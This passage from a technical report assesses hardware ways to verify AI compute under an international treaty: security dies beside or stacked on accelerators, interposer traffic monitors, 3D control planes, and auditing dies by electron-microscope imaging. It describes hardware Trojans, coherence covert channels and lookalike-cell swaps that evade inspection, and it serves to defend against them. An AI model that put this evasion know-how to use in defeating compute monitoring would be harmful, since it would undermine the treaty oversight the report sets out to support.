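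Memory makers are also adding processors to memory. Petrie and Aarne think these could run verification software, because they would have direct access to weights and could take snapshots. But Choudhari, van Rissenbeck and Rossow point out in *Memclave* that in commercial versions the host programs the processor and shares its memory, so a compromised host can interfere with the code and data there. To be independent of the host, a security die would need its own firmware and a region of memory that the compute die could not access.

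Open designs have made some progress towards this. Scheffler (2026) describes Occamy, a working open-source system with two 12-nanometre chiplets and 32 gibibytes of HBM2E on a 65-nanometre interposer. It peaks at 876 billion double-precision operations a second, far fewer than a leading accelerator, and Scheffler still treats end-to-end open chiplets as a future goal. Auditors might be able to start from an open design like Occamy, which already works with HBM, although it is a complete processor and not a die that inspects another processor's traffic.

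#### Work that never reaches external memory

A chiplet under the memory cannot observe data that the compute die keeps in its own SRAM. Corsair, an extreme case, has 2 gigabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes a second, 375 times that of its external memory. About 500 Corsairs could hold a trillion-parameter model in SRAM alone, at one byte per parameter. They would need more space for intermediate results, but much of the work would be invisible to a chiplet on the memory side.

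The 500 accelerators would still have to exchange data over their external links, where an interlock would record the exchange. The usefulness of a memory-side die therefore depends on the accelerator. The die would observe a great deal during training on an H100, because the gradients and weights are too large for SRAM, but the external links are a better place to monitor inference on an accelerator built around SRAM.

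### An interposer that checks the traffic

Nabeel and colleagues designed their active interposer for a system of 64 small ARM processor cores, divided among four chiplets, with four more chiplets for shared memory.

When a core sends a request, a circuit in the interposer attaches the core's identity to it, so one chiplet cannot pose as another. A transaction monitor in front of the memory then compares the identity, the address and the type of access with a list of permissions, and drops any request the list does not allow. The monitor returns the same error after the same delay whether the address is protected or unused, so an attacker cannot use the refusal to tell which it is. Another part of the monitor can stop a core from writing a particular value, such as a secret key, into shared memory.

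In simulation, the monitor stopped one core from overwriting another's result and blocked an attempt to copy a key. Power was 13 per cent higher than in the same system without security features, and the longest signal delay was about 1 per cent longer. The interposer stayed the same size. Each monitor held 16 rules for addresses and 16 for data, and doubling the number of rules roughly doubled most of the overheads.

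Chacon, Mandal and colleagues (2021) showed in *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems* that such monitors miss some attacks. Processors keep temporary copies of data in caches, and a cache-coherence system sends messages between them so that none uses an outdated copy. In their attack, a program on one chiplet encoded a message in the addresses it wrote to. The coherence system broadcast the writes to every chiplet, and a Trojan on another chiplet read the message from the addresses. Every request was legal, and the channel carried 4.22 megabits a second using only 0.013 per cent of the network's bandwidth.

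Chacon and colleagues' defence places coherence checkers in the interposer. Some check each message as it leaves a chiplet, including whether the sender's stated identity is correct and whether it has permission to access that region of memory. Others sit beside the memory controllers and prevent announcements from reaching chiplets that aren't permitted to access the data. If a chiplet sends a forbidden message, the whole system stops. This is a safe response to an attack, but it would also let a malicious chiplet halt the machine at any time, so a treaty design would probably need to isolate the offending chiplet instead. Chacon and colleagues warn that doing so safely would require substantial changes to the coherence system.

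In a simulated system of eight chiplets with eight cores each, the checkers slowed standard processor benchmarks by about 4 per cent on average. One speech-recognition program, sphinx3, slowed by about 27 per cent, because about 68 per cent of its requests to the second-level cache did not find the data there and had to go through the interposer. Adding more queues for waiting messages reduced the average slowdown to about 2 per cent.

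#### Why the figures do not transfer to accelerators

The simulated interposer ran at 250 megahertz with links 64 or 128 bits wide. A 128-bit link carries 4 gigabytes a second, so the eight chiplets together could send 32 gigabytes a second. The H100's memory traffic is about 94 times that. A checker running at the same clock speed would have to examine 12,000 bytes, or 375 HBM transfers, every cycle. Designers could use many checkers in parallel, but we can't tell from the simulation how much power or area they would need.

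The slowdown could be larger or smaller on an accelerator. AI workloads often read large amounts of data from memory, so they are closer to sphinx3 than to the average benchmark. But the simulated cores were simple ones that wait for each memory request to finish, while a graphics processor keeps thousands of operations in progress and can work on something else during a short delay. A few extra cycles might barely slow an accelerator, but it could still slow down badly if the checkers could not match its bandwidth.

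These circuits also serve a different purpose, which is to decide whether a chiplet may use a region of memory. An accelerator's compute die normally has permission to use all of its HBM, so it could carry out a forbidden training run without breaking any access rules. A treaty interposer would need additional circuits to measure the traffic or record samples of it. The existing monitors are closer to what a licence gate requires, because they could refuse all memory requests once a licence had expired, and the compute die would have no other route to the HBM.

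#### Manufacture in older factories

The strongest argument for the active interposer is that it doesn't need an advanced factory. Nabeel and colleagues used a 90-nanometre process for theirs, and Williams and colleagues think a trusted domestic factory could realistically make interposers at 65 or 90 nanometres. Larger features should also be easier to inspect. But a treaty interposer would serve two states, and one state's trusted domestic factory would be foreign to the other.

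Williams and colleagues also report that moving the network and voltage regulators out of the chiplets and into the interposer reduced the total silicon footprint by 18.5 per cent. Their secured system used 3.2 per cent less power than an unsecured one on a passive interposer. This is consistent with the 13 per cent increase that Nabeel and colleagues found, because Nabeel and colleagues compared two active interposers that differed only in their security features. The savings come from the new layout, and the security circuits still consume power. Williams and colleagues leave support for UCIe to future work.

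The interposer extends under every die, so auditing it means examining a much larger piece of silicon than a small security die. Most of the interposer is empty, with circuits filling only 2.68 per cent of its area in the design that Williams and colleagues describe. Nabeel and colleagues suggest confining the transistors to one small chip embedded in the package, like the bridges Intel uses to connect neighbouring dies.

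For an accelerator, such a bridge could sit under the edge of the compute die where the external links leave it. It would have to handle about 1 terabyte a second (roughly 4,100 bytes per cycle at 250 megahertz) instead of 4 terabytes, and auditors would only have to examine a small chip. In effect, it would be a security die on the external links, mounted under the compute die's connections instead of beside them.

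## Mounting beside the compute die or bonding on top of it

An assembler can solder a security die to the interposer beside the compute die, or bond it on top of the compute die. A stacked die can tap signals deep inside the processor that a neighbouring die could not reach. But the compute die's manufacturer has to plan for those taps, and in a treaty between rival states, the verifying state may trust that company least.

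### Soldering the die to an interposer

Assembly with microbumps, which are usually short copper pillars capped with solder, typically goes as follows.

1. The foundries finish the wafers for the compute die and the security die. They or a test company add microbumps, check each die by pressing fine needles onto its pads, and cut the wafers up. The memory maker tests its HBM stacks separately.
2. The assembler places the dies that passed on an interposer wafer, melts the solder and fills the gaps with resin.
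3. The assembler thins the interposer from behind until its vertical copper channels appear, adds larger bumps and cuts the wafer up.
4. The assembler solders each interposer to a substrate, fits the lid and tests the whole package.

A silicon bridge is a smaller alternative to the interposer. The substrate maker embeds it under the place where two dies will meet, and the assembler solders the edge of each die to it. Power reaches both dies directly through the substrate.

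Inspectors have the best access to the security die before step 2, while it is loose. They can test it with their own equipment and set samples aside for destructive analysis. Once the die is on the interposer, testers can't reach most of its connections and have to use a small test port. If the wires to that port run through the compute die, a dishonest compute die could alter the results. The security die should therefore have its own test connections to the outside of the package.

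The assembler handles both dies after the audit, so both states have to trust or watch it. In *ToSHI*, a survey of security in multi-die packages, Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues name TSMC and Amkor among the companies that assemble them. They found no independent body that certifies chiplets as trustworthy, and they say packaging research has concentrated on reliability and barely addressed security.

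### Bonding copper to copper

Hybrid bonding joins two dies without solder. Each die has a flat layer of insulator with small copper pads set into it, and the two layers bond directly to each other.

1. The foundries test the dies on their wafers. The bonding company then covers each wafer with the insulating layer, forms the copper pads and polishes the surface until it is almost perfectly flat.
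2. The company cuts up the security wafer, cleans the dies and places each one on a compute die. The insulating surfaces stick on contact.
3. Heating the wafer to a few hundred degrees makes the copper expand, so that facing pads press together and fuse.
4. The company fills the space around the small dies, tests the bonded pairs and cuts the wafer up.
5. An assembler mounts each pair on an interposer with HBM, as it would an ordinary compute die.

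Test needles leave marks that would spoil the bonding surface, so full electrical testing normally comes before the final polish. This is awkward for a treaty because someone has to process the security die again after its last full test. Inspectors would need to supervise that work or sample the finished dies.

The dies can be bonded in two orientations. In face-to-face bonding, the wiring sides touch, which gives the shortest paths between circuits. One die needs through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical copper channels through its body, to bring in power and data from the package. In face-to-back bonding, the wiring side of one die touches the bare back of the other, so every signal between them must pass through a TSV. TSVs take up space that transistors could use, and designers can fit fewer of them than bond pads. Face-to-face bonding is therefore better for a security die that taps many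 signals.

### How the two mountings compare

| | Beside the compute die, with microbumps | On the compute die, with hybrid bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Joints per square millimetre (illustrative) | About 494 at a 45 µm pitch | About 12,300 at a 9 µm pitch |
| Energy per bit | About 1.6 to 3.5 picojoules | About 0.2 picojoules |
| Heat | The security die has its own path to the lid | Both dies share a path |
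| Parts lost if attachment fails | Possibly the compute die and the HBM | The compute die |
| Changes to the compute die | A link or a few wires at its edge | Pads above each tapped circuit |
| Choice of foundry for the security die | Wide | Limited to wafers the bonding company can finish |

#### Density

The number of joints that fit in an area is inversely proportional to the square of their spacing, or pitch. At a pitch of 45 µm, one square millimetre holds (1,000 ÷ 45)<sup>2</sup> joints, or about 494. At 9 µm it holds about 12,300, which is 25 times as many.

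The position of the joints matters as much as their number. An internal signal going to a die mounted beside the compute die has to travel through the compute die's own wiring to a link at the edge. If the second die is bonded on top, a bond pad can sit directly above the circuit that produces the signal.

In 2006, Mysore, Agrawal and colleagues worked out in *Introspective 3D Chips* that a stacked debugging layer would need 1,024 signals per cycle to follow a processor like the Pentium 4. These included memory addresses and values, the current position in the program, instructions, register contents and cache misses. With one joint per signal, the joints would occupy about 2.1 square millimetres at a 45 µm pitch, or 0.08 square millimetres at 9 µm.

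Suppose a security die took 1,024 signals from each of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip. The joints would cover about 398 square millimetres at a 45 µm pitch, but only about 16 at a 9 µm pitch. The die still could not process all the signals at once, because at an assumed 1.5 gigahertz they would carry about 37 terabytes a second, more than ten times the H100's memory bandwidth.

However, it could follow one unit at a time, at 192 gigabytes a second, and switch between units unpredictably. This would suit Petrie and Aarne's idea of re-checking a single unit's work. A modern unit handles far more numbers per cycle than a Pentium 4 did, so 1,024 signals might cover its instructions and addresses but not all its data.

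#### Energy

In workshop slides from Stanford (2026), Ralph Wittig of AMD puts the energy needed to move a bit at about 12 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for memory on the circuit board, 3.5 for HBM connected by microbumps, and 0.2 for memory attached by hybrid bonds. The joints account for only part of the difference, because up to 90 per cent of HBM's power can go to moving data, mostly sideways.

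The same slides include a d-Matrix test device that stacks a logic die and a memory die face to face. It uses 0.35 picojoules per bit at a 36 µm pitch, which is much closer to the spacing of microbumps than of hybrid bonds. Most of the saving therefore seems to come from stacking the dies rather than from the finer joint.

For an interlock on the external links, the difference in power between mounting the chiplet beside the compute die and bonding it on top hardly matters. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (Scheffler, Benz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the side-by-side link in the open-source Occamy system uses 1.6 picojoules per bit. At that rate, sending the H100's 1,028 gigabytes a second of external traffic across one more link would take about 13 watts. A hybrid-bonded connection at 0.2 picojoules per bit would take under 2 watts. Both are small compared with the 1,200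 watts of a B200.

Carrying Blackwell's 8 terabytes per second of memory traffic over an extra side-by-side link would take about 102 watts, compared with 13 for a stacked connection. That is a good reason to put a security die in a stack if it has to intercept memory traffic.

#### Heat

Heat leaves the package through the lid or cooling plate above the dies. If the security die is on the interposer, its heat goes straight up, although neighbouring dies also warm it. If it sits on top of the compute die, the compute die's heat has to pass through it.

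A rough calculation suggests that this is manageable for a thin die. Scheffler and colleagues put the B200's total die area at 1,600 square millimetres, so 1,200 watts averages 0.75 watts per square millimetre. At that power density, 50 µm of silicon would add about 0.3°C, assuming a conductivity of 120 watts per metre per degree. A 2 µm insulating layer with a conductivity of 1.4 would add about 1.1°C. By comparison, a 20 µm layer of solder joints and resin would add 7.5°C at an assumed conductivity of 2.

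These figures are averages, and hot spots on the compute die could be several times worse. The security die would also have to work for years at roughly the compute die's temperature. A designer could instead put the security die underneath, next to the package wiring, keeping the compute die close to the cooler. But power and data for the compute die would then have to pass through or around the security die. Mysore and colleagues estimated that a processor of their time needed about 1,000 pads for data and another 1,000 for power and ground. A B200 draws roughly 1,500 amperes, and carrying that current through a small security die would fill much of it with power channels.

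#### Yield

Manufacturers try to discard faulty dies before joining them. If they paired untested compute dies with a 90 per cent yield and untested security dies with a 95 per cent yield, only 85.5 per cent of the pairs would work, even with perfect joints. Bonding two whole wafers together is simpler than placing dies one by one, but the manufacturer cannot leave out the faulty dies, and the process wastes silicon when the dies differ in size. Placing tested dies individually is therefore the better fit for a small security die.

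Dust spoils hybrid bonds more easily than solder joints, because a speck can hold the surfaces apart over an area much wider than itself. However, a failed hybrid bond may cost less, because the bonding company can test each pair before anyone adds HBM. A bad microbump joint may go undetected until the security die, compute die and HBM are all on the same interposer.

If attaching a security die ruined one in every 100 finished packages, and each sells for $30,000, the loss would be about $300 per good package, or 1 per cent of the price. That would use up much of the 1 to 2 per cent increase that Petrie and Aarne think developers would ordinarily accept. The true loss would be smaller, because the selling price is well above the cost of the parts.

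#### Layout and choice of factory

The states can choose almost any foundry for a security die that sits beside the compute die. Vashistha and colleagues give the example of an interposer that holds a 14-nanometre memory die from one foundry and a 22-nanometre processor from another. If the compute die already has a standard link such as UCIe, its designers need to know little about the security die.

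The link is harder to open to audit. High-speed links depend on partly analogue circuits called PHYs, which Scheffler and colleagues consider the biggest hurdle to fully open chiplets. The manufacturing data that designers need is openly available only for older processes, mainly at 130 and 180 nanometres. Occamy avoids analogue circuits by using an all-digital link, but it carries only about 8 gigabytes a second in each direction. A redesign called Ramora raises this to 130 gigabytes a second with faster PHYs, which is enough for the H100's PCIe traffic but not for NVLink.

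A stacked die can avoid most of this circuitry. Its connections are so short that Mysore and colleagues needed only one simple amplifier for each. In this respect, a stacked die could be easier to audit than one mounted beside the compute die on the interposer.

A security die bonded on top of the compute die would be much harder to reuse across accelerator designs than one mounted beside it. Its pads have to line up with particular circuits on the compute die, and those circuits move with every new design. Each accelerator generation would need a new security die and a new audit, unless manufacturers agreed to route the same signals to the same positions. The surfaces of the two dies also have to match in material, flatness and pad spacing, so the bonding company has to process wafers from both foundries.

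### The 3D control plane

The closest precedent for a stacked security die is 3Dsec, a research project involving the US Naval Postgraduate School and two University of California campuses. It ran from March 2010 to February 2015 with sponsorship from the US National Science Foundation, according to CPS-VO's *3Dsec*, the project's page on a research network's website. The researchers wanted to add security functions to commercial processors without making ordinary customers pay for them. They called the added die the control plane and the processor the computation plane.

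#### Tapping and overriding signals

Because the processor had to work normally without the control plane, its designers would add switches instead of simply routing signals up and back. The switches would stay in their normal position until a control plane took them over. *Hardware Trust Implications of 3-D Integration*, by Huffmire, Levin and colleagues, lists five such circuits, each needing one or more posts, or vertical connections.

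| Circuit | Effect | Posts per signal |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling | Stops a signal in the processor | 1 |
| Tapping | Copies a signal to the control plane | 2 |
| Inserting | Sends a signal from the control plane into the processor | 2 |
| Rerouting | Sends a signal only to the control plane | 3 |
| Overriding | Replaces a signal with one from the control plane | 3 |

The main worked example, from *Hardware Assistance for Trustworthy Systems through 3-D Integration* (Valamehr, Tiwari and colleagues, 2010), protected the cache, which programs on a processor share. A spy program can fill the cache with its own data, let a victim program run, and then time its reads to find out which entries the victim displaced. The pattern of displaced entries can reveal parts of an encryption key.

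To prevent this, the control plane tapped the address of each read or write, the identity of the program responsible and a bit marking protected operations. It also kept a record of locked cache entries. If one program was about to displace another's locked entry, the control plane overrode the cache's write-enable signal to keep the entry in place.

#### What the processor had to provide

The cache monitor needed access to the processor's address wires and to a register identifying the current program. It also needed a way to recognise protected operations, so the processor's designers could add either two new instructions or a register that the operating system would set. On an ARM926EJ-S, a small embedded processor, Valamehr and colleagues estimated that the monitor would need fewer than 100 posts, taking up about as much silicon as 50 bits of memory.

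The effect on performance was also small. In simulation, reserving a quarter of a 32-kilobyte cache for an encryption program slowed other programs by 0.2 per cent on average. The cache circuit ran at 151 megahertz on a programmable chip both with and without the monitor. That test left out the delay of the vertical connections, but adding a worst-case estimate of 0.29 nanoseconds would not have changed the result.

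*A 3-D Split Manufacturing Approach to Trustworthy System Development* (Valamehr, Sherwood and colleagues, 2013) describes a later design with general-purpose connection points, so that one processor could accept different control planes. Adding 128 of these points increased the area of a very simple processor by about 4.5 per cent, and the share would be smaller on a larger processor. Mysore and colleagues had estimated that connections for all 1,024 of their signals would add 0.021 square millimetres to a Pentium 4's area and 0.9 per cent to its power. Running the same signals to a monitor on the same die would have taken about 20,000 amplifiers instead of 1,024.

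The evidence for the control plane comes from simulations and programmable chips that imitated both dies. The 2013 paper still left manufacturing a stacked prototype to future work. *3D Integration* (Knechtel, 2019), a review of security in stacked chips, cites the 2010 paper for monitoring a processor while it runs.

#### An honest processor with flaws

The researchers assumed that the processor might contain accidental flaws and run malicious software, but not hardware Trojans. They also assumed that a trusted facility would join the dies. Both assumptions are a problem for a treaty in which the host's industry makes the compute die.

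Huffmire and colleagues acknowledge that if the processor has been compromised, nobody can be sure that a post carries the intended signal. A host could connect the taps to a small decoy circuit that runs a permitted program while the rest of the die trains a forbidden model. The security die would then receive false data even though the joints work correctly. In 2013, Valamehr and colleagues likewise did not believe that adding a layer to a processor full of malicious circuits could make the combination highly trustworthy.

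Huffmire and colleagues' advice on keeping the control plane independent is more useful for a treaty. They warn that a processor could cut off the control plane's power, overheat it by working too hard, or read and change its messages to the outside world. Ideally, they would give the control plane its own external connections, and they list short-range radio and optical links to the circuit board as ways to do this. The control plane could also control the connections that both dies use, although it might slow the processor's traffic if it were made with an older manufacturing process. The two dies could take turns using the same pins, which would avoid adding pins or reserving some for the control plane. The worst option is for the control plane to send its messages through the processor.

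A security die beside the compute die gets this independence more easily, because the interposer can bring power and data to each die separately. In a face-to-face stack with the security die on top, its connections to the package usually run through the compute die. The security die could encrypt and sign its messages to prevent tampering, but the compute die could still block them.

### Matching the mounting to the control point

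The choice depends on which signals the security die needs and who made the compute die.

| Control point | Better mounting | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reset, clock and voltage-enable signals | Beside the compute die | A few wires are enough |
| External links | Beside the compute die or on a bridge | The traffic already leaves from the edge |
| HBM traffic | In a stack beneath the memory | Less energy, and no taps inside the compute die |
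| Instructions and data inside the compute die | On the compute die | A neighbouring die cannot reach them independently |

Placing a die beneath the HBM would mean co-designing mostly with the memory maker. That may be politically easier if the memory comes from a third country, but the compute die's memory controller might still need changes.

Stacking the security die on the compute die requires the closest cooperation with the manufacturer, which would have to disclose part of the compute die's layout. The manufacturer probably regards that layout as a trade secret. It would also learn exactly which signals the security die observes, so a dishonest manufacturer would know where to hide unmonitored circuits. The joints would lie between the two dies, where they are harder to inspect than wires on an interposer, although the dies would also be harder to separate.

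Stacking is attractive if a manufacturer that both states trust makes the compute die, because the taps could support detailed claims about the computation. The taps add much less if the host's own industry makes the compute die, since their accuracy depends on the die that the verifying state is trying to check. In that case, a first security die should sit beside the compute die and control its external links. It would observe less of the computation, but a false internal signal could not hide traffic that has to pass through the security die.

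## Making and auditing the security die before assembly

The security die is easiest to audit while it is still loose. A procedure that both states could accept might run as follows.

1. The states agree on an open design and publish its source code.
2. Each state turns the source code into a layout, the file that tells a foundry where to put every transistor and wire. Both use the same software and settings, and they check that the two files are identical.
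3. A foundry makes the dies on a mature process while inspectors from both states watch. Alternatively, two foundries make them.
4. Inspectors number the dies and lock them in containers under both states' seals.
5. The states draw numbers at random, and each takes its own sample of dies to its own laboratory.
6. The laboratories photograph the dies under electron microscopes, which destroys them, and compare the images with the layout.
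7. If both laboratories are satisfied, the remaining dies stay sealed until an assembler mounts them under the inspectors' supervision.

### Design, layout and foundry

A deliberate flaw in the design would appear in every die and match the layout, so imaging can't replace a review of the design. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an open-source guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years to design, perhaps starting from an existing project such as OpenTitan. Two states could easily staff such a project, and each could put the same amount of work into looking for mistakes.

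Identical layout files show that neither state altered the result on its own, but both may have used the same compromised software. Each state should therefore also extract the circuit from the layout with its own tools and check it against the source code.

Nabeel and colleagues point out that trusted foundries usually can't offer the newest processes because of the cost. They also feared that making both an interposer and separate security chiplets in such foundries would be uneconomic. Defence ministries have their own trusted-foundry schemes, but a treaty needs a foundry that two rivals will accept, perhaps in a third country. Inspectors there could count the wafers and compare the masks, the stencils that print the circuit, with the layout, but they could not easily check every setting on every machine.

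Using two foundries, one for each state, makes sense mainly if every package contains a die from each. If each foundry instead made half the dies, each state would still distrust the half made by the other's foundry. The two foundries would probably also build the circuit from different components, which would mean auditing two layouts.

### Comparing the images with the layout

Designers build digital circuits from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do a simple job such as turning a 1 into a 0. To check the cells, a laboratory grinds silicon off the back of the die until a scanning electron microscope can show the transistor layer. Software then compares each cell in the image with the cell that should be there.

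Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues tested this in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), using images of four chips that Puschner and colleagues had published in 2023. To imitate a Trojan, Puschner and colleagues had made six cells on each chip differ from the layout. They seem to have swapped the cells in the layout files rather than the silicon, which makes little difference to the comparison.

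Puschner and colleagues mainly compared pictures of whole cells, while Dorschel and colleagues compared the positions of vias, vertical metal connections that show up as bright dots.

| Process | Swaps found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Swaps found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
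| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The 2026 method found all 24 swaps, but at 65 nanometres it misidentified bright specks in the images as vias. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using both methods together. Their result is encouraging, but with so few swaps, the true miss rate could be as high as 12 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. They also developed the method on the same images they used to test it.

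The analysis took about 5 hours on a laptop for the 90-nanometre chip and 25 to 28 hours for the 28-nanometre one, including a few hours of human review.

Dorschel and colleagues do not give the size of the chips or the time needed to photograph them. Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues (2018) give the most detailed figures for both in *Detecting Hardware Trojans Inserted by Untrusted Foundry using Physical Inspection*. They scanned a smart-card die 1.5 millimetres square, which took from 6 seconds to more than 265 hours depending on the settings. The fastest scans were too blurred to be useful. A scan with pixels about 10 nanometres wide and 3.2 microseconds spent on each took 21 hours and 42 minutes.

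Their detection results are weaker evidence, because they edited the changes into images and compared those with better images of the same chip, not with a layout. But a later figure for how long the whole process takes is similar. *Chiplets may have to prove themselves for secure operation* (Edwards, 2021) reports that Mark Tehranipoor, one of Vashistha's co-authors, put the time at about 30 hours and hoped to reduce it to 10.

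### A small die on an old process

Suppose the security die has an area of 4 square millimetres. At the smart-card rate of 21 hours and 42 minutes for 2.25 square millimetres, one scan would take about 39 hours. Scanning the B200's 1,600 square millimetres at the same rate would take about 21 months, and its smaller transistors would need finer pixels, which take longer to scan. Auditing an on-die security block would take as long, because the audit has to cover the whole compute die.

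The time saved comes mostly from having fewer transistors. Moving the same circuit to an older process makes each feature larger, which allows larger pixels, but the die grows too, so the number of pixels stays about the same.

A die made on an older process is easier to audit because its cells are easier to tell apart. Dorschel and colleagues scored pairs of cells from 0 to 1 by how many of their vias line up. The average score was 0.35 to 0.37 on the three older processes and 0.5 at 28 nanometres. They expect cells on newer processes to be even harder to tell apart.

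There is also less public research beyond about this point. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on reconstructing circuits from hardware. The work on imaging chips mostly covers processes from 180 to 28 nanometres. Four papers deal with FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors that came next, and none with the gate-all-around transistors now entering production. Intelligence agencies may have much more advanced methods, but a state can't easily convince its rival with a method it keeps secret.

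Images of a chip can also reveal trade secrets. Karadağ and colleagues think researchers can publish them legally only if the design and the foundry's manufacturing data are both open. Outside experts, as well as the two states, could therefore check a security die made on one of the open 130- or 180-nanometre processes. For closed designs, Tehranipoor proposed that independent "provers" receive the layout in confidence and compare it with the images. The states would then have to find a prover they both trusted.

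But an old process limits what the die can do. Re-checking one of a B200's computing units, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, would take a processor about as powerful as that unit, which would occupy about 8 square millimetres, a 192nd of the B200's area. If an older process needed ten times as much space, the die would cover about 83 square millimetres and one scan would take more than a month. A first security die should probably omit re-checking and handle only licences, keys and traffic records. Even then, an interlock fast enough for NVLink might need a newer process than 130 nanometres, which would make the audit harder.

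### Changes that imaging may miss

In all four cell libraries, Dorschel and colleagues found pairs of cells that do different jobs but look almost or exactly the same from the back. Most of these pairs are opposites, such as an inverter, which flips a bit, and a buffer, which leaves it unchanged. At 28 nanometres, five pairs had identical via patterns. Puschner and colleagues chose their swaps at random, so an attacker who swapped lookalike cells would escape detection more often than the table suggests.

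Dorschel and colleagues demonstrated the danger by altering the design files of Ibex, an open-source processor. Swapping two cells at 28 nanometres, or three at 65, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. A similar change to a security die might let unapproved software read the die's signing keys. An ordinary test could expose this Trojan, because an unprivileged program would succeed in a forbidden action. A Trojan that waited for a trigger would be harder to find, but it would require altering more cells.

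One remedy is to leave the look-alike cells out of the design. In the 28-nanometre version of Ibex, excluding nine types of cell increased the area by only 0.013 per cent and power by only 0.022 per cent. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. The states could apply this rule when they generate the layout.

Altered doping is harder to detect. Foundries add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how transistors behave. Changing the dopants can change what a circuit does without any change visible in an ordinary image. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), inspectors looking for such changes have to examine the contact layer as well as all the metal layers. Dorschel and colleagues say some microscope techniques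 can reveal dopants, but they expect good images of an entire die to be costly and exclude this kind of attack from their study. Because the foundry is best able to alter the doping, the difficulty of detecting such changes is a strong reason to have inspectors there during manufacture.

Images of the transistor layer can also miss changes to the wiring above it. Finding those changes requires stripping the die layer by layer, and Vashistha and colleagues say a full reconstruction takes months and 50 to 100 samples. The states could do this once to check the masks. But if the foundry had altered the wiring on only 1 per cent of the dies, fully examining five dies would have less than a 5 per cent chance of finding an altered one.

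Tehranipoor also warned that Trojans that weaken a key generator are extremely difficult to find, even with full physical analysis. Anyone who could use such a Trojan to predict a security die's session keys could read or forge its traffic. To reduce the risk, each state could load a secret random number into the die, which would combine the two numbers with its own random output. The keys would then be hard to predict as long as at least one of the three inputs stayed secret and the circuit combined them correctly.

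### How many dies to destroy

If a fraction *f* of the dies is altered and inspectors examine *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The table gives the sample needed for a 95 per cent chance. The microscope times are illustrative and assume 39 hours per die.

| Share of dies altered | Altered dies in a fleet of 4 million | Dies to examine | Time on ten microscopes |
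|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400,000 | 29 | 5 days |
| 1% | 40,000 | 299 | 7 weeks |
| 0.1% | 4,000 | 2,995 | 16 months |

The required sample size hardly depends on the size of the fleet, as long as the fleet is much larger than the sample, but a larger fleet allows more cheating to go undetected. A secret training run may need only thousands of accelerators, so for a fleet of 4 million the states should probably plan for the 0.1 per cent case. They could spread the work over the years of production or buy more microscopes. Each state would need its own sample, so the audits would destroy about 6,000 dies in total, a small share of such a large order.

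A changed mask is much easier to catch, because every die printed from it has the same change. To alter only a few dies, the foundry would need extra masks or would have to treat some wafers differently, and the inspectors could watch for either.

The formula assumes that the dies are selected at random. The selection should take place after the dies are under seal, or the foundry could put good ones where inspectors will look. To stop either state from controlling the selection, each could choose a secret number and publish a hash of it. Once both hashes are public, the states would reveal their numbers and combine them to select the dies.

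It also assumes perfect detection. If imaging catches only half of the altered dies it examines, the sample for the 1 per cent case rises from 299 to 598. If imaging can't show the change at all, examining more dies won't help.

Finally, the dies must not be swapped after the audit. Petrie and Aarne suggest seals and round-the-clock cameras like those used to monitor nuclear material, although they note that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated. Checks on finished packages would provide a second chance to catch a swap.

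Testing 80 chips from a lot of 1,000 has a 95 per cent chance of finding a Trojan only if about 3.7 per cent or more of the chips contain one. If just one chip had been altered, the chance would be 8 per cent. Vashistha and colleagues therefore claim too much when they say that a buyer who finds no Trojan in the 80 can be 95 per cent confident that the other 920 are clean.

### Reconfigurable logic and voting dies

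Petrie and Aarne list two ways to depend less on imaging. One is to use an FPGA, a chip whose logic blocks can be rewired after manufacture by loading a configuration file. Its regular structure should make physical irregularities easier to find. The states can also publish the configuration and vary the arrangement of the circuit from one device to the next, so the foundry would not know where to put a Trojan.

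Existing FPGAs would be a poor choice, though. Karadağ and colleagues report that manufacturers usually keep the format of the configuration file secret and that public tools for decoding it are incomplete. Most FPGAs also load the file from outside memory each time they power on, and researchers have often broken the encryption that protects it. A treaty would need an open FPGA design with a fixed circuit that accepts only approved configurations, and the states would have to image that circuit like any other.

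The other option is redundancy, in which each package contains dies from different makers that check one another's outputs. With three dies, two can outvote a faulty or compromised third. The areas below are illustrative and assume a fixed-function die of 4 square millimetres and an FPGA that takes 20 times as much space for the same logic.

| Arrangement | Silicon area | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
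| One fixed die | 4 mm² | Everything depends on one audit |
| One FPGA | 80 mm² | Large, and needs a secure way to load its configuration |
| Two dies that must agree | 8 mm² | Either maker can block agreement |
| Three dies that vote | 12 mm², plus any voting circuit | Two makers can collude |

The dies would also need space between them and extra wiring, but three small ones would still take up less than 1 per cent as much area as a B200's dies. Attaching them could cost more. If attaching each die ruined 1 per cent of packages, as in the earlier illustration, three would add about 3 per cent to the price of a good package, which is more than Petrie and Aarne think developers would ordinarily tolerate.

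Voting among three security dies would make a licence gate more reliable. In the earlier fail-closed example, if the dies failed independently, about 30 accelerators would lose two of their three dies and stop in the first year, instead of 1,000. But the gate would need a circuit to count the votes, and both states would have to trust that circuit.

A system that only reports does not need a voter. Each die signs its own report, and the verifying state checks whether the reports agree. With one die from each bloc, a compromised die could cause a false alarm but could not stop the accelerator or make a false report pass unnoticed. Voting does not protect confidentiality, however. If all the dies handle unencrypted data or hold the session keys, a backdoor in any one of them could leak the host's secrets, so the host would still want to image samples of every die it did not make.

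## Defence programmes for trusted dies in untrusted packages

The US Defense Department has faced a similar problem for more than twenty years. Its weapons need trustworthy chips, but commercial companies, many of them abroad, run the most advanced factories. Its programmes are the closest thing to practical experience with a security die, although only the United States had to trust the chips.

### Approving the factory

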